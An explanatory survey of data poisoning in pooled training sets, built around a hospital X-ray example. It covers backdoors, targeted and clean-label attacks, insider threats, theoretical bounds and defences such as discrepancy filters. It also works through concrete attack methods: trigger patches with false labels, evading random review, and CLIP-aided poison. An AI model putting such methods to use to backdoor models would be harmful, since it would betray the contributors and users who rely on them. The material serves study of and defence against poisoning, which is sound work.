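# How one malicious contributor can poison a shared training set

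## Pooled training data and the people who can alter it

A pooled training set combines examples from several people or organisations to train one machine-learning model. Hospitals pool scans because a single hospital may see too few cases of a disease to train a useful model, and banks do the same with fraud records. Each person, team or organisation that supplies data is a *contributor* (papers also use data owner, source or party), and the combined set is the *pool*. The finished model reflects everyone's data, but a contributor usually has no way to check what the others put in.

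For example, 20 contributors might each supply 5,000 samples to a pool of 100,000, so each contributes 5% of the data. The samples could be chest X-rays labeled "pneumonia" or "healthy", used to train a model to predict the label of a scan that was not in the pool.

### From collection to training

*SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attackers who cooperate, describes the process as a chain. Data owners give raw data to a data provider, who combines it and turns it into a training set and a test set. A model trainer then uses the training set, along with code and a model design that may come from elsewhere, to produce the model. In practice, several people tend to share the provider's work, and they differ a good deal in how much of the pool they can alter.

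The first stage is collection, when the data owner decides which records to send. A dishonest owner can add, alter or leave out samples, but only within its own share, which is 5,000 scans in the example. The next stage is labelling, when an annotator attaches the answer that the model should learn. Annotators may work for the contributor or for the project as a whole. They normally cannot change the scans, but they can affect more of the pool than a contributor can. If ten annotators split the whole pool evenly, each sets 10,000 labels.

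A curator then merges the shares, converts file formats, removes duplicates, throws out samples that look broken and sets some data aside for testing. The curator therefore has access to all 100,000 samples and can delete honest ones. Finally, the pipeline engineer runs the scripts that feed the data into training and can change samples after everyone else has finished checking them. Duddu and colleagues mention attacks in which a data owner or provider alters only the order in which training uses the data, and an engineer in charge of the loading script has at least as good an opportunity to do this.

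A test set drawn from a shared pool is unreliable for detecting tampering by a contributor to that pool. Suppose a contributor has altered 100 scans and their labels, and the curator sets aside a random tenth of the pool for testing. About ten of the altered scans will land in the test set with the attacker's labels, and if a model has learned the attacker's rule, its answers on those ten will be marked correct.

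In federated learning, contributors keep their data and instead send model updates to a server that combines them. A dishonest contributor can tamper with their update directly, which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) class as model poisoning in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

### Data poisoning and its three aims

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wants. In a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev and colleagues trace the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. In 2008, researchers wrote "spam" emails full of words from legitimate mail, and a spam filter trained on them began to block legitimate mail too.

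Both of these were *availability attacks*, which lower a model's accuracy in general. The attacker ideally wants to make the model unusable. In the X-ray pool, a contributor might swap the labels on thousands of scans. This is the crudest aim and the easiest to notice. Vassilev and colleagues observe that routine accuracy figures usually reveal such an attack, and that simple label-swapping may need a large percentage of poisoned samples to work at all.

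A *targeted attack* changes the model's answer on a few inputs that the attacker has chosen in advance, such as one patient's scan. An attacker who controls the labels can insert several close variants of that scan marked "healthy", and the model learns the wrong answer for it while classifying other patients' scans as before. The 2025 paper *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* describes these attacks as harder to detect because overall performance barely drops.

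A *backdoor* is misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the *trigger*. In the standard early demonstration, BadNets (2017), Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabelled them as a class they had chosen. The trained model then assigned any image with the patch to that class. Later researchers used physical objects as triggers, such as sunglasses and earrings against face recognition. A backdoor requires more of the attacker than the other two aims, because someone must also get the trigger into the input when the model is in use, but it works on inputs the attacker had never seen at training time.

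Sources differ on whether a backdoor is a kind of targeted attack. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) counts it as a special kind, and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) also groups the two together when it divides poisoning attacks into two categories. The NIST taxonomy separates them, which is more useful for pooled data because a defender who searches for a repeated pattern may find a backdoor, but a targeted attack on one scan has no such pattern.

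An attacker can pursue any of the three aims with *clean-label poison*, meaning samples whose labels look correct to a human reviewer. Vassilev and colleagues instead define the term as poisoning by an attacker who controls the samples but not the labels. Their example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus software then labels it. In the hospital example, the poison would be a set of scans of healthy lungs, correctly labeled "healthy", each with the same faint mark in one corner. If the model comes to associate the mark with health, it may later classify a marked scan as healthy even though it shows pneumonia. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than those with false labels, probably because the model can already predict "healthy" from the lungs, so learning the mark improves its predictions less.

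Poisoning can also help an attacker learn about other contributors' data. Duddu and colleagues collected 28 papers in which tampering at training time made a later attack easier. Several of these concern membership inference, which means working out whether a given record was in the training set. They explain that poisoned samples lengthen the data's "tail" of unusual cases, which models tend to memorise individually, but they describe the link as a correlation. It is still a concern for hospitals, because membership in the pool can itself disclose a diagnosis.

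### How to count poison

The size of an attack can be measured by its *poison count*, the number of poisoned samples, or its *poison fraction*, their share of all samples in the pool. If one of the 20 contributors poisons 100 of its 5,000 scans, the count is 100 and the fraction is 0.1%, but the poisoned scans make up 2% of that contributor's data. The signal is therefore much weaker for a curator who examines the merged pool than for one who examines each contributor's scans separately. By altering only its own scans, the contributor can reach a poison fraction of at most 5%, which would require poisoning all of them.

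Researchers measure an attack by its *attack success rate*, the share of test inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. For a backdoor, a tester adds the trigger to scans that show pneumonia and counts how many the model now classifies as healthy. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023), in *Mithridates*, call the same quantity backdoor accuracy. They count any non-trivial value as a success for the attacker, reasoning that a model that misbehaves only occasionally can still do harm in a car or a credit decision. For targeted attacks, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* argues that a single aggregate rate hides how much easier some inputs are to attack than others. For example, a 50% success rate could mean that the attack has even odds of working on each patient, or that it always works on half of them and never on the rest.

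### Why 100 samples in 100,000 can matter

Training adjusts the model to make its average error small. The error on a single sample is the *loss*, which is near zero when the model gives the sample's label a high probability and grows as that probability falls. With 100 poisoned samples in a pool of 100,000, the quantity that training pushes down is

average loss = 0.999 × (mean loss on clean samples) + 0.001 × (mean loss on poisoned samples).

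The second term is small, but its share of the loss grows as the model gets better at its real task. Suppose the poisoned samples are pneumonia scans with a small white square in the corner and the label "healthy", and no clean scan has the square. A good model that ignores the square will give "healthy" a probability of perhaps 1% on these scans. With the usual logarithmic loss, each poisoned scan then has a loss of −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. If one scan in a thousand is poisoned, this adds 0.0046 to the average. The poison accounts for about 8% of the remaining loss when the mean loss on clean scans is 0.05, and nearly a third when the clean loss has fallen to 0.01. The model can reduce this part of the loss by learning the rule "square means healthy", which doesn't raise the loss on clean scans because none of them has the square. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe the result as a model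 that has learned two tasks, its main one and the attacker's.

An attacker who puts false labels on 100 pneumonia scans but leaves out the square achieves little. If the pool has 10,000 scans that look much like these, 9,900 of them still have the right label, and a model that minimises average loss will still answer "pneumonia" with about 99% confidence. But among scans *with the square*, the attacker supplied all 100 labels. The model learns about a pattern largely from the labels of the samples that contain it, so if nobody else uses the attacker's pattern, there are no correct labels to outweigh the false ones.

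This also suggests why a larger pool may protect less than one would hope. Adding 180 honest contributors lowers the poison fraction to 0.01%, but the poisoned scans still all agree with one another, and the model still sees all 100 of them in one pass through the data. Arithmetic alone can't determine how much the larger pool helps, because each poisoned scan now has a tenth of its former weight in the average. However, experiments on language models have found that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their fraction of the data.

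The argument shows only that a model with the backdoor has a lower average loss than one without it, but training does not always find the model with the lower loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov stress that a backdoor's success depends heavily on hyperparameters, the settings an engineer fixes before training starts, such as the size of each adjustment to the model. They measure this dependence with a "resistance point", the smallest percentage of poisoned data at which backdoor accuracy begins to rise rapidly.

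Poisoning can also noticeably reduce a model's ordinary accuracy. Duddu and colleagues trained a model on 25,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, using a white patch as the trigger. Accuracy fell from about 87% without poison to 78% with 5% poison. The 5% figure comes from their results, but their text gives fractions a hundred times smaller, so the exact rate is uncertain. If 5% is right, the poison equals the entire share of one contributor in 20. People would notice a nine-point loss, so an attacker has good reason to poison much less than their whole share.

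### Insiders, careless colleagues and stolen accounts

Much of the research on poisoning considers an outsider who plants text or images on the web, or signs up for a crowd-sourcing site, and waits for someone to collect the data. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a person with limited resources could in this way control a fraction of the public datasets used for training. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume that an attacker's costs rise roughly in proportion to the amount of data compromised, because the attacker has to set up and maintain each additional account and hide it from moderators.

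An *insider*, meaning here someone with legitimate access to the pool or the pipeline who misuses it, or whose account an attacker has taken over, has several advantages. A contributor already has 5,000 places in the pool, knows the file format and labelling rules, has thousands of genuine samples to imitate, and has probably learned from past rejections what the curator's checks catch. If reviewers open a random 1% of the pool, a contributor who knows this can calculate that 100 poisoned scans have about a 37% chance of escaping inspection, and that clean-label ones may pass even if a reviewer opens them. Reviewers also trust partner hospitals, so they are likely to attribute slightly odd scans to a different scanner.

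The distinction between insiders and outsiders is not always clear. A contributor who fills out its share of the data with images from the web may submit under its own name images that an outsider has poisoned.

*Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses "insider" more broadly, for anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. That includes former staff and outside contractors, which for a training pool would include a labelling firm. CISA separates people who intend harm from those who are negligent or make a mistake, and it also describes collusion, where an outside criminal recruits an insider. The page has no category for hijacked accounts, but a security expert commenting in Security Magazine in September 2026 counted them as compromised incidents, alongside malicious and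 negligent ones.

For a training pool, the division between malicious and careless contributors is the more practical one. A malicious contributor chooses the pattern and the label, and can adapt when a check gets in the way. A careless one has no goal, and random labelling errors mostly have very little effect, like the 100 unmarked scans above. But careless errors can also be systematic. If a hospital's portable scanner prints a marker on the image and staff use it mainly for the sickest patients, the model may learn to detect the marker instead of the disease. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mention similar "natural" backdoors, in which an ordinary object such as a tennis ball is enough to change a classifier's answer. These are not strictly poisoning, since nobody intended them, but they make the model just as wrong.

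When an attacker hijacks an account, the contributor whose name is on the data has done nothing. The attacker gets that contributor's access and trusted status, but may not know the checks as well. The right response also differs from the one for a malicious contributor, because expelling the hospital would punish the victim and leave the stolen password in circulation. Telling the cases apart is hard while the data is coming in. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*, Rex Booth, the security chief of the software vendor SailPoint, argues that when somebody uses legitimate credentials, it is extremely difficult to tell whether the cause is malice, a mistake or a stolen account. Documented insider cases give some help with motive, usually after the fact. A curator who finds 100 strange scans submitted through a valid login has to decide what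 to do with them before anyone knows why they are there.

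## What theory says about one bad source among many

Theorists studied malicious training data well before anyone attacked worm detectors or spam filters. Their proofs cover every learning algorithm, or every attacker, of a given kind, which no experiment can do. But the proofs rely on simplifying assumptions, some of which are unrealistic for a real shared training set.

### The limit for a single dataset

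Most of this work uses *PAC learning* ("probably approximately correct"), in which an algorithm succeeds if, with high probability, it returns a model whose error is within a small margin of the best available model's. When all the samples are honest, collecting more of them can make the margin as small as desired. Kearns and Li showed in 1993 that if an attacker corrupts each sample with probability α, no algorithm can guarantee an error below α/(1−α), even with unlimited data. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) considered an attacker who reads the whole dataset before choosing what to corrupt, and found a higher limit of 2α. If α is 5%, the entire share of one contributor in 20, the limits are about 5.3% and 10%. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) compares its results with these two.

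A rare kind of case shows why. Suppose that a faint shadow appears in 5.26% of honest chest X-rays and always means pneumonia. In the pool of 100,000 scans, the 19 honest contributors supply about 5,000 scans with the shadow, all labelled "pneumonia". The attacker fills their whole share with 5,000 more, labelled "healthy". An algorithm given only the merged pool finds an even split, as it would if the shadow were harmless and the attacker had written "pneumonia". It can therefore only guess, and a wrong guess means an error on 5.26% of future scans, which equals α/(1−α). A pool ten times larger doesn't help, because it has 50,000 scans on each side.

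The attacker has chosen a kind of scan so rare that their false labels can match the correct ones in number, so the correct labels don't outweigh them. The damage is therefore limited by the size of the attacker's share of the training set. At a poison fraction of 0.1%, the two limits fall to about 0.1% and 0.2%, which few people would notice in an accuracy figure.

### An attack on any learning procedure

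Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, asked what an attacker can achieve against every learning procedure, including those with built-in defences. In their model, m parties (contributors) take turns sending labelled samples, and a fixed procedure trains a model on all of them. At the start, the attacker picks k parties to corrupt. Each sample from a corrupted party must come from a distribution within distance p of that party's honest one, where distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. At p = 1 the attacker can submit anything, while at p = 0.1 about nine samples in ten can still be honest. *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, the 2018 preprint of the same work, gives two reasons to limit p: an attacker may want to avoid suspicion, or may control only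 part of the process that generates a party's data.

Now take any bad property of the finished model, such as a high error rate or a wrong answer for one particular patient. Even without an attack, it has some probability μ of arising, because the honest samples are partly a matter of luck. Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that some (k,p)-poisoning attack raises this probability to

μ^(1 − p·k/m), which is μ + Ω(p·k/m).

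The Ω means that the increase is at least p·k/m times some constant, and the constant depends on μ.

The attack uses *rejection sampling*, an idea from cryptographic research on how a cheat can bias a coin toss among several parties. When a corrupted hospital's turn comes, the attacker draws an ordinary scan from that hospital's honest data. They then simulate the rest of the process by drawing random scans for the remaining turns and training a model on the resulting dataset. If the simulated model has the bad property, the attacker submits the scan. Otherwise they discard it and draw another.

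An attacker who did this at every turn would make the bad outcome certain, raising its probability from μ to 1, a factor of 1/μ. An attacker who controls only a share q of the turns multiplies the probability by at least (1/μ)^q, on a suitable average over which parties they control. With μ = 5% and one fully corrupted party in 20, the factor is 20^(1/20), or about 1.16, so a 5% chance of a bad model rises to about 5.8%. If that party must also keep nine tenths of its data honest, the chance rises only to 5.08%. In the paper's own example, corrupting half of the parties raises a 1% chance to 10%.

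One bad contributor can add more than 0.8 percentage points. The theorem gives a minimum that an attacker can achieve against any procedure, and Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on specific systems do better. Rejection sampling only makes failures that could already happen by chance more likely. A model almost never learns by accident that a white square means "healthy", so for a backdoor μ is close to zero. Rejection sampling would raise a one-in-a-million chance to about two in a million, whereas an attacker who adds the square to 100 scans and relabels them doesn't depend on that chance.

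More worryingly, every scan the attacker submits is genuine and correctly labeled. The attacker cheats only in choosing which scans to submit, so a reviewer who opened all 5,000 would find nothing wrong with any of them.

In practice the attack would be very hard to carry out. The attacker must be able to draw samples like those of every other party. Mahloujifar and colleagues defend this assumption by analogy with cryptography, where security proofs assume the adversary has any information that might leak. The attacker must also train a model for each simulation. At μ = 5%, the first scan alone takes about 20 attempts on average, and there are 5,000 scans to choose. The proof also shows only that at least one choice of k parties gives the stated increase, so some of the 20 hospitals might not be able to achieve it.

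### Comparing contributors with one another

The limits for a single dataset ignore which contributor supplied each sample. Konstantinov and colleagues found that this information helps, provided that fewer than half of the contributors are corrupt. In their notation, which differs from that above, N contributors supply m samples each, k of the contributors are *honest*, and α is the fraction who are corrupt. The attacker can see everybody's data, know the learning algorithm and completely rewrite the corrupt contributors' data. The honest samples all come from the same distribution.

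Their method depends on a measure of how much two datasets differ, the *discrepancy distance*. For datasets A and B it is

d(A, B) = the largest value, over all models h that the trainer could choose, of |average loss of h on A − average loss of h on B|.

If a model misclassifies 8% of one hospital's scans and 20% of another's, and no other model has a wider gap, the discrepancy is 12 percentage points. Konstantinov and Lampert used the same measure in an earlier paper, *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources* (2019). They preferred it to general-purpose statistical distances, many of which are hard to estimate from limited data and pick up differences irrelevant to the model.

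The filter computes the discrepancy between every pair of contributors' datasets. It accepts a contributor whose dataset is within a set threshold of at least half of the others, and the trainer then merges the accepted datasets and trains as usual. Honest contributors pass because their datasets are random draws from the same distribution, so the discrepancies between them shrink as the datasets grow. A malicious contributor can also pass, but only with a dataset close to at least one honest contributor's, because fewer than half of the contributors are corrupt. No model's average loss can differ much between those two datasets, which limits how far the malicious one can distort the training. The trainer doesn't need to know α or whether there is an attacker.

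For common types of model, the error above that of the best available model is then at most of the order of

1/√(km) + α/√m,

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term is the usual rate for learning from all the honest data, and the second is the price of the corruption. With 20 contributors, 5,000 scans each and one attacker, the terms are 0.0032 and 0.0007, which add up to about 0.0040. A hospital that trained alone on its own 5,000 scans would get 1/√5,000, or 0.0141. By this measure an honest hospital is better off in a pool with one attacker than on its own.

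Including the constants doesn't change the conclusion. The general form of the theorem multiplies the two terms by 2 and 6, and the matching guarantee for a hospital on its own has a factor of 2. This gives about 0.011 for the pool and 0.028 for the lone hospital. The pool's guarantee stays better with up to four attackers among the 20, but not with five.

Konstantinov and colleagues also consider an attacker who inspects all the datasets before deciding which contributors to corrupt. The second term then becomes the fourth root of α divided by √m, and the total in the example rises to about 0.0099. They suspect that the fourth root comes from their method of proof and that the real penalty is smaller.

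These guarantees are compatible with the universal attack, which works against any procedure, because the attack needs a bad outcome that already has a reasonable chance of happening. A good learning procedure with plenty of data rarely produces a model with a high average error, so an attacker who wants that outcome has only a small probability to amplify.

The filter is hard to apply to a modern neural network. Konstantinov and colleagues don't consider how much computation it needs, and calculating the discrepancy requires a search through every model that the trainer could choose. A large enough network can also memorise 10,000 scans with any labels. Some setting of its weights would therefore be right on every scan from one hospital and wrong on every scan from another, so the discrepancy would be at its maximum for every pair of hospitals, and the filter could not tell honest hospitals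 from dishonest ones. For practical training methods in federated learning, Yin and colleagues and Alistarh and colleagues both proved related guarantees in 2018, with nearly the same rate plus an extra term of 1/m. But their proofs typically need assumptions such as a convex loss function (one with no separate valleys for training to get stuck in), which neural networks don't satisfy.

### Merging the data and forgetting who sent it

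Konstantinov and colleagues proved in their Theorem 2 that merging all the shares and then using a training method that tolerates some bad samples cannot be robust in general. If a fraction α of contributors is corrupt, then for any such procedure there is a data distribution and an attacker for which the error exceeds α/(8(1−α)) with a probability of more than 1 in 20, even though a perfect model exists. With one corrupt contributor in 20, this bound is about 0.66%, and it stays the same however many scans each hospital adds.

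Merging the hospitals' data discards useful information, as the example of the faint shadow shows. In the merged pool, 5,000 scans with the shadow are labelled "pneumonia" and 5,000 are labelled "healthy". If the curator has kept the hospitals' names, they can see that 19 hospitals have about 260 scans with the shadow each, all labelled "pneumonia", while the twentieth has 5,000, all labelled "healthy". The attacker has the same power in both cases, so the curator's advantage comes entirely from knowing which samples belong together. A code number for each hospital is enough, so projects that remove names for privacy can still keep this information. Other methods also rely on it, including ensembles that train one model per contributor.

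This theorem is about the worst case. Merging may do little harm if the attacker picked a common kind of scan or made only a few random changes. But a curator who deletes the contributor field gives up the possibility of a guarantee and cannot easily get it back.

### More contributors or more data from each

Recruiting more contributors does not always reduce the harm from corrupt ones. Konstantinov and colleagues showed in Theorem 3 that if a fixed fraction α of contributors is corrupt and each contributor supplies m samples, no procedure can guarantee an error below α/(8m). This limit does not depend on the number of contributors, so only collecting more samples from each can lower it.

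Suppose 200 contributors each submit ten scans, and ten of the contributors are malicious. One kind of scan is so rare that only ten honest contributors have an example, and each has just one. Each malicious contributor submits nine honest scans and one of the rare kind with the opposite label. The curator then finds ten contributors on each side and nothing else to distinguish them, so knowing who submitted each scan doesn't help. With 2,000 contributors, 100 of them malicious, the split would still be even, with about 100 on each side. But if each of the original 200 had submitted 5,000 scans, nearly every honest contributor would have examples of the rare kind, about 26 each, and the honest contributors would outnumber the malicious ones by 19 to one.

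The case of a single attacker is more favourable. If only one contributor is corrupt however large the pool becomes, α shrinks as others join, and the learning rate returns to what it would be without an attack, apart from constants. The rate for the filter shows the same pattern:

| Contributors | Scans from each | Corrupt contributors | 1/√(km) + α/√m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.0040 |
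| 200 | 5,000 | 10 | 0.0017 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.0011 |
| 20 | 50,000 | 1 | 0.0012 |

The last three pools all contain a million scans. When 5% of contributors are corrupt, 20 contributors who supply 50,000 scans each are better than 200 who supply 5,000 each. A project that accepts anyone who signs up should probably assume that the number of attackers grows in proportion to the number of contributors, while a consortium of known hospitals may be closer to the case of one attacker.

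The theorems' upper and lower bounds on the error are far apart. For 20 contributors with 5,000 scans each, the unavoidable error from Theorem 3 is about 0.000001, while the corruption term in the upper bound is 0.0007 before constants. The true increase in average error from one bad contributor could lie anywhere in between.

### Honest contributors whose data differ

The filter assumes that honest hospitals draw their scans from the same distribution, but real hospitals have different scanners and patients. If one hospital treats mostly children, its scans will still differ from everyone else's however much data it contributes. The threshold, meanwhile, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√m, so with enough scans the filter will reject this hospital if the difference affects any model's accuracy. The project could raise the threshold to keep the hospital in, but an attacker's data could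 then deviate by the same additional amount without being rejected.

Qiao (2018), in *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, studied contributors whose data differ but who agree on a single correct labelling rule. He showed that if everyone must receive the same model, one liar makes a guarantee impossible, even with unlimited data. The proof needs only two hospitals that see a kind of scan no other hospital has, where one labels it "pneumonia" and the other "healthy". Data from the other hospitals can't show which of the two is lying, so a shared model must fail the honest one at least half the time.

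The solution is to give each contributor its own model. In the example, each hospital gets a model that agrees with its own labels, so the honest hospital's model works for it, and it doesn't matter whether the liar's does. Qiao designed a procedure that still lets contributors benefit from each other's data. It looks for a group of at least 90% of the contributors whose samples a single model can fit without error, then tests that model on fresh samples from everyone. Contributors for whom the model works keep it and leave, and the search repeats with the rest. With high probability, at least half leave in each round. Once liars might make up more than a tenth of those remaining, each remaining contributor trains alone. With 20 contributors and one possible liar, there are at most two shared rounds, after which no more than five contributors train alone.

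Qiao measures the *overhead*, which is the total number of samples needed divided by the number needed to learn from one contributor's distribution. If all n contributors learned separately, the overhead would be about n. His procedure reduces it to the order of ηn + ln n, where η is the fraction of malicious contributors, as long as n is not too large compared with the complexity of the models. With one malicious contributor among 20, the overhead is about 4 instead of 20, ignoring constants. He also proved that the ηn term is unavoidable in the worst case.

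Finding the consistent group can take exponentially many attempts when there are many liars, and Qiao conjectures that no fast algorithm can avoid this while keeping the overhead low. With a single liar, the procedure avoids this problem by leaving out each contributor in turn. A more serious obstacle in medicine is the assumption that honest labels follow one rule perfectly. Radiologists disagree about real scans, so there may be no model that fits all the labels from even an honest group.

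In Konstantinov and Lampert's method, the trainer keeps a small, trusted reference dataset and gives less weight to contributors whose data differ more from it. This requires neither identical data nor an honest majority. A second term in the calculation spreads the weight across contributors, and a setting, λ, controls how strong that term is. When λ is very large, every sample counts equally, as in a simple merger, and when it is close to zero, only the contributor closest to the reference set counts. The method protects the trainer's target population, but the children's hospital would still get less weight if the reference scans came from adults. The theory also assumes a weaker attacker, who can choose the distribution of their data but not the individual samples.

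### Backdoors and average error

The guarantees from the filter and from Qiao's procedure limit a model's average error on honest data. Since no honest scan has the white square, a model could have a backdoor that works every time and still satisfy all of them. The guarantees limit targeted attacks on a single patient's scan almost as little. The (k,p)-poisoning result does cover a wrong answer on one chosen input, but it describes what an attacker can achieve and offers the defender no protection.

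The filter is also unlikely to catch a small backdoor. If an attacker alters 100 of their 5,000 scans, the average error of any model on that share changes by at most 2 percentage points. The threshold has to be loose enough to admit honest hospitals that differ by chance. For 20 hospitals with 5,000 scans each and a 95% guarantee, Konstantinov and colleagues' formula for yes-or-no classifiers implies a threshold of at least 11 points, and more for complex models. Each hospital would have to supply about 148,000 scans to bring the threshold down to 2 points, and 100 poisoned scans would then be less than 0.1% of the attacker's share.

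## Experiments on classifiers with one poisoned contributor

Proofs about average error barely limit backdoors, so the evidence on what one contributor can do with a trigger comes mainly from experiments. Most of these train *classifiers*, models that sort inputs into a fixed set of categories, on small public image collections, because each trial requires training a model again. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2023, and their models are tiny by 2026 standards.

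### How the model learns the trigger

The way a model picks up a BadNets trigger, a patch on relabelled images, is easiest to see in *logistic regression*, one of the simplest classifiers. Suppose it has to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel (0 for black, 1 for white) by a weight and adds up the results:

score = constant + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and the probability of "7" = 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

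A clear 1 might score −5, which gives "7" a probability of 0.7%. The top-left pixel is black in clean images, so its weight is multiplied by zero and has no effect on their scores.

An attacker turns the corner pixel white in 100 images of 1s and labels them "7". At first the model's predictions match none of these labels, so training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Thousands of correctly labelled 1s counteract any change to the weights for the stroke of the 1, but no clean image counteracts a change to the corner weight, because none has a white corner. Once that weight reaches 10, a white corner turns a score of −5 into +5, and the model gives "7" a probability of 99.3%. Every other 1 with a white corner gets the same extra 10 points, including those the attacker has never seen.

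A neural network has many layers and no single weight for the patch, but the same imbalance exists.

### One poisoned contributor among twenty

Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) ran the experiment closest to a shared pool with one malicious contributor. Their paper, *SafeNet*, studies *secure multiparty computation*, in which contributors split their data into scrambled pieces and send them to several servers, which can train a model on the combined data without any of them being able to read it. This protects the contributors' privacy and guarantees that the servers carry out the training correctly, but it doesn't stop a contributor from submitting poisoned data, and no curator can inspect the samples.

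The researchers took the 1s and 7s from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and divided them among 20 contributors. One contributor added 100 images of 1s with a white top-left pixel and the label "7". The resulting logistic regression model classified all 100 test 1s with the white pixel as 7s, while its accuracy on clean images stayed at about 99%. Results were similar in all four cryptographic set-ups the researchers tried.

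MNIST has about 13,000 training images of these two digits. If the researchers used all of them, each contributor had about 650, and the poison fraction was about 0.8%. The poisoned images would have made up 13% of the attacker's own submission. A curator who could read that submission might well notice them.

Chaudhari and colleagues also tried two targeted attacks, in which the contributor submitted 100 chosen images with false labels and no patch. In one version, the targets were images that another model classified correctly and with high confidence. In the other, they were images on which that model had low confidence. The attacks succeeded on 98% and 94% of the targets. The researchers then repeated all three attacks on the full set of ten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing photographs, where the backdoor made the model call T-shirts trousers. There was one poisoned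 contributor each time, with 100 poisoned samples:

| Data | Model | Contributors | Poison fraction | Backdoor | Targeted, high confidence | Targeted, low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | Logistic regression | 20 | about 0.8% | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| Ten digits | Logistic regression | 20 | about 0.17% | 100% | 83% | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Neural network, three hidden layers | 10 | about 0.17% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

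The fractions in the last two rows assume the standard training sets of 60,000 images. The ten-digit test is closest to the hospital example, with 20 contributors and a poison fraction not far above 0.1%.

In the experiments with only 1s and 7s, the targeted attacks lowered the model's accuracy by about 10 points when the targets were high-confidence images and by about 5 when they were low-confidence ones. Part of this fall comes from the targets themselves, which were test images and so counted as errors when the model misclassified them. MNIST has only about 2,160 test images of these two digits, so 98 new mistakes alone lower accuracy by 4.5 points. On ten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, which each have 10,000 test images, the model with a targeted attack was only about 1.8 points less accurate than the one with a backdoor. Chaudhari and colleagues say that monitoring standard accuracy figures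 can't detect these attacks. That seems right for the backdoor, but someone who knew what accuracy to expect on the 1s and 7s would probably notice a fall of 10 points.

The success rates also depend on conditions that favoured the attacker. In the targeted attacks, the contributor already had the exact images that the model would later classify. A hospital could do this only to a patient whose scan it already holds. The backdoor faced an easier test than many real triggers would, because the researchers tested the patch on the same kind of image that the attacker had put it on. The contributors' data differed only moderately, so the attacker's own data was a fair sample of everyone else's.

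The same researchers showed that a trigger does not have to be a visual mark. In Adult, a table of census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, they noticed that nobody with a high income had the value 1 in the column for capital losses. They used that value as the trigger, adding it to low earners' records and falsely labeling those records "high income". Any pool of patient records probably also has combinations of values that appear in no record.

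### An attacker who sees only part of the data

Many earlier researchers let the attacker choose which samples to poison from the entire training set, which no contributor could do. In *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) restricted the attacker to a few samples, samples from only some classes, or samples from a different *domain*, meaning images of the same things from another source. A hospital with an unusual scanner would face the last restriction.

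All three restrictions made the standard attacks significantly less successful. In the tests on classes and domains, this held even with 1,000 poisoned images, or 2% of the training set. Success fell most for the trigger that blends a faint pattern into the whole image. Li and colleagues attribute this to *entanglement*. A network uses any feature that reduces its error, so it learns to link the target label to both the trigger and whatever else the poisoned images have in common. If they all show cats, the model partly learns "patch on a cat", so the patch works less well on a truck.

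The hardest case for the attacker was a clean-label attack with access to only one class, where the network can get the label right from the images' ordinary features. In this case, Li and colleagues raised the success rate of a simple patch by 187% with an addition to the attack. They tested it on the VGG-16 network with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Since a success rate cannot exceed 100%, the patch alone must have worked on at most 35% of inputs. When the attacker's only constraint was having few samples, the same patch reached 87.8% on the same network.

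The addition relies on CLIP, a public model trained to match images with captions, which the attacker uses in place of the data they can't see. CLIP helps them add faint noise that hides the ordinary content of a poisoned image from a network, leaving the trigger as the main thing to learn. Li and colleagues also used CLIP to design triggers that stand out more. These succeeded on more than 98% of inputs when the attacker had few samples, and clean accuracy barely changed.

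Seeing only part of the training data handicaps a single contributor, but a public model can make up for much of this. CLIP may be less useful for X-rays because it learned mostly from everyday pictures, although medical versions exist. A backdoor from a children's hospital might also fail on adults even without any of these measures, but a consortium could not know in advance whether it would.

### Poison with correct labels

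The attacks by Chaudhari and colleagues used false labels, which a radiologist could spot by opening the right scans. Clean-label attacks avoid this by keeping the labels correct and changing the images in ways that affect the network but look harmless to a reviewer. A network converts each image into a list of numbers, called *features*, which its last layer uses to choose a class. *Poison Frogs!* (Shafahi et al., 2018) introduced *feature collision*, in which the attacker makes small changes to a picture of, say, a frog until its features nearly match those of one particular picture of an airplane. A reviewer still sees a correctly labeled frog, but a model trained to classify those features as "frog" will probably classify the airplane as a frog too.

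Other researchers have adapted the idea behind this targeted attack to backdoors. For example, they slightly distort the poisoned images to make their real content harder for the network to use, then add a patch and leave the correct label in place.

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, tested several of these attacks under the same conditions. They first reproduced the original set-ups and confirmed high success rates, including 92% for feature collision with 50 poisoned images. Then they changed one condition at a time:

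- When the trainer randomly flipped and cropped the images during training, which is routine practice, success fell to 51%.
- When the attacker had prepared the poison on a different network from the one the trainer used, it fell below 20%.
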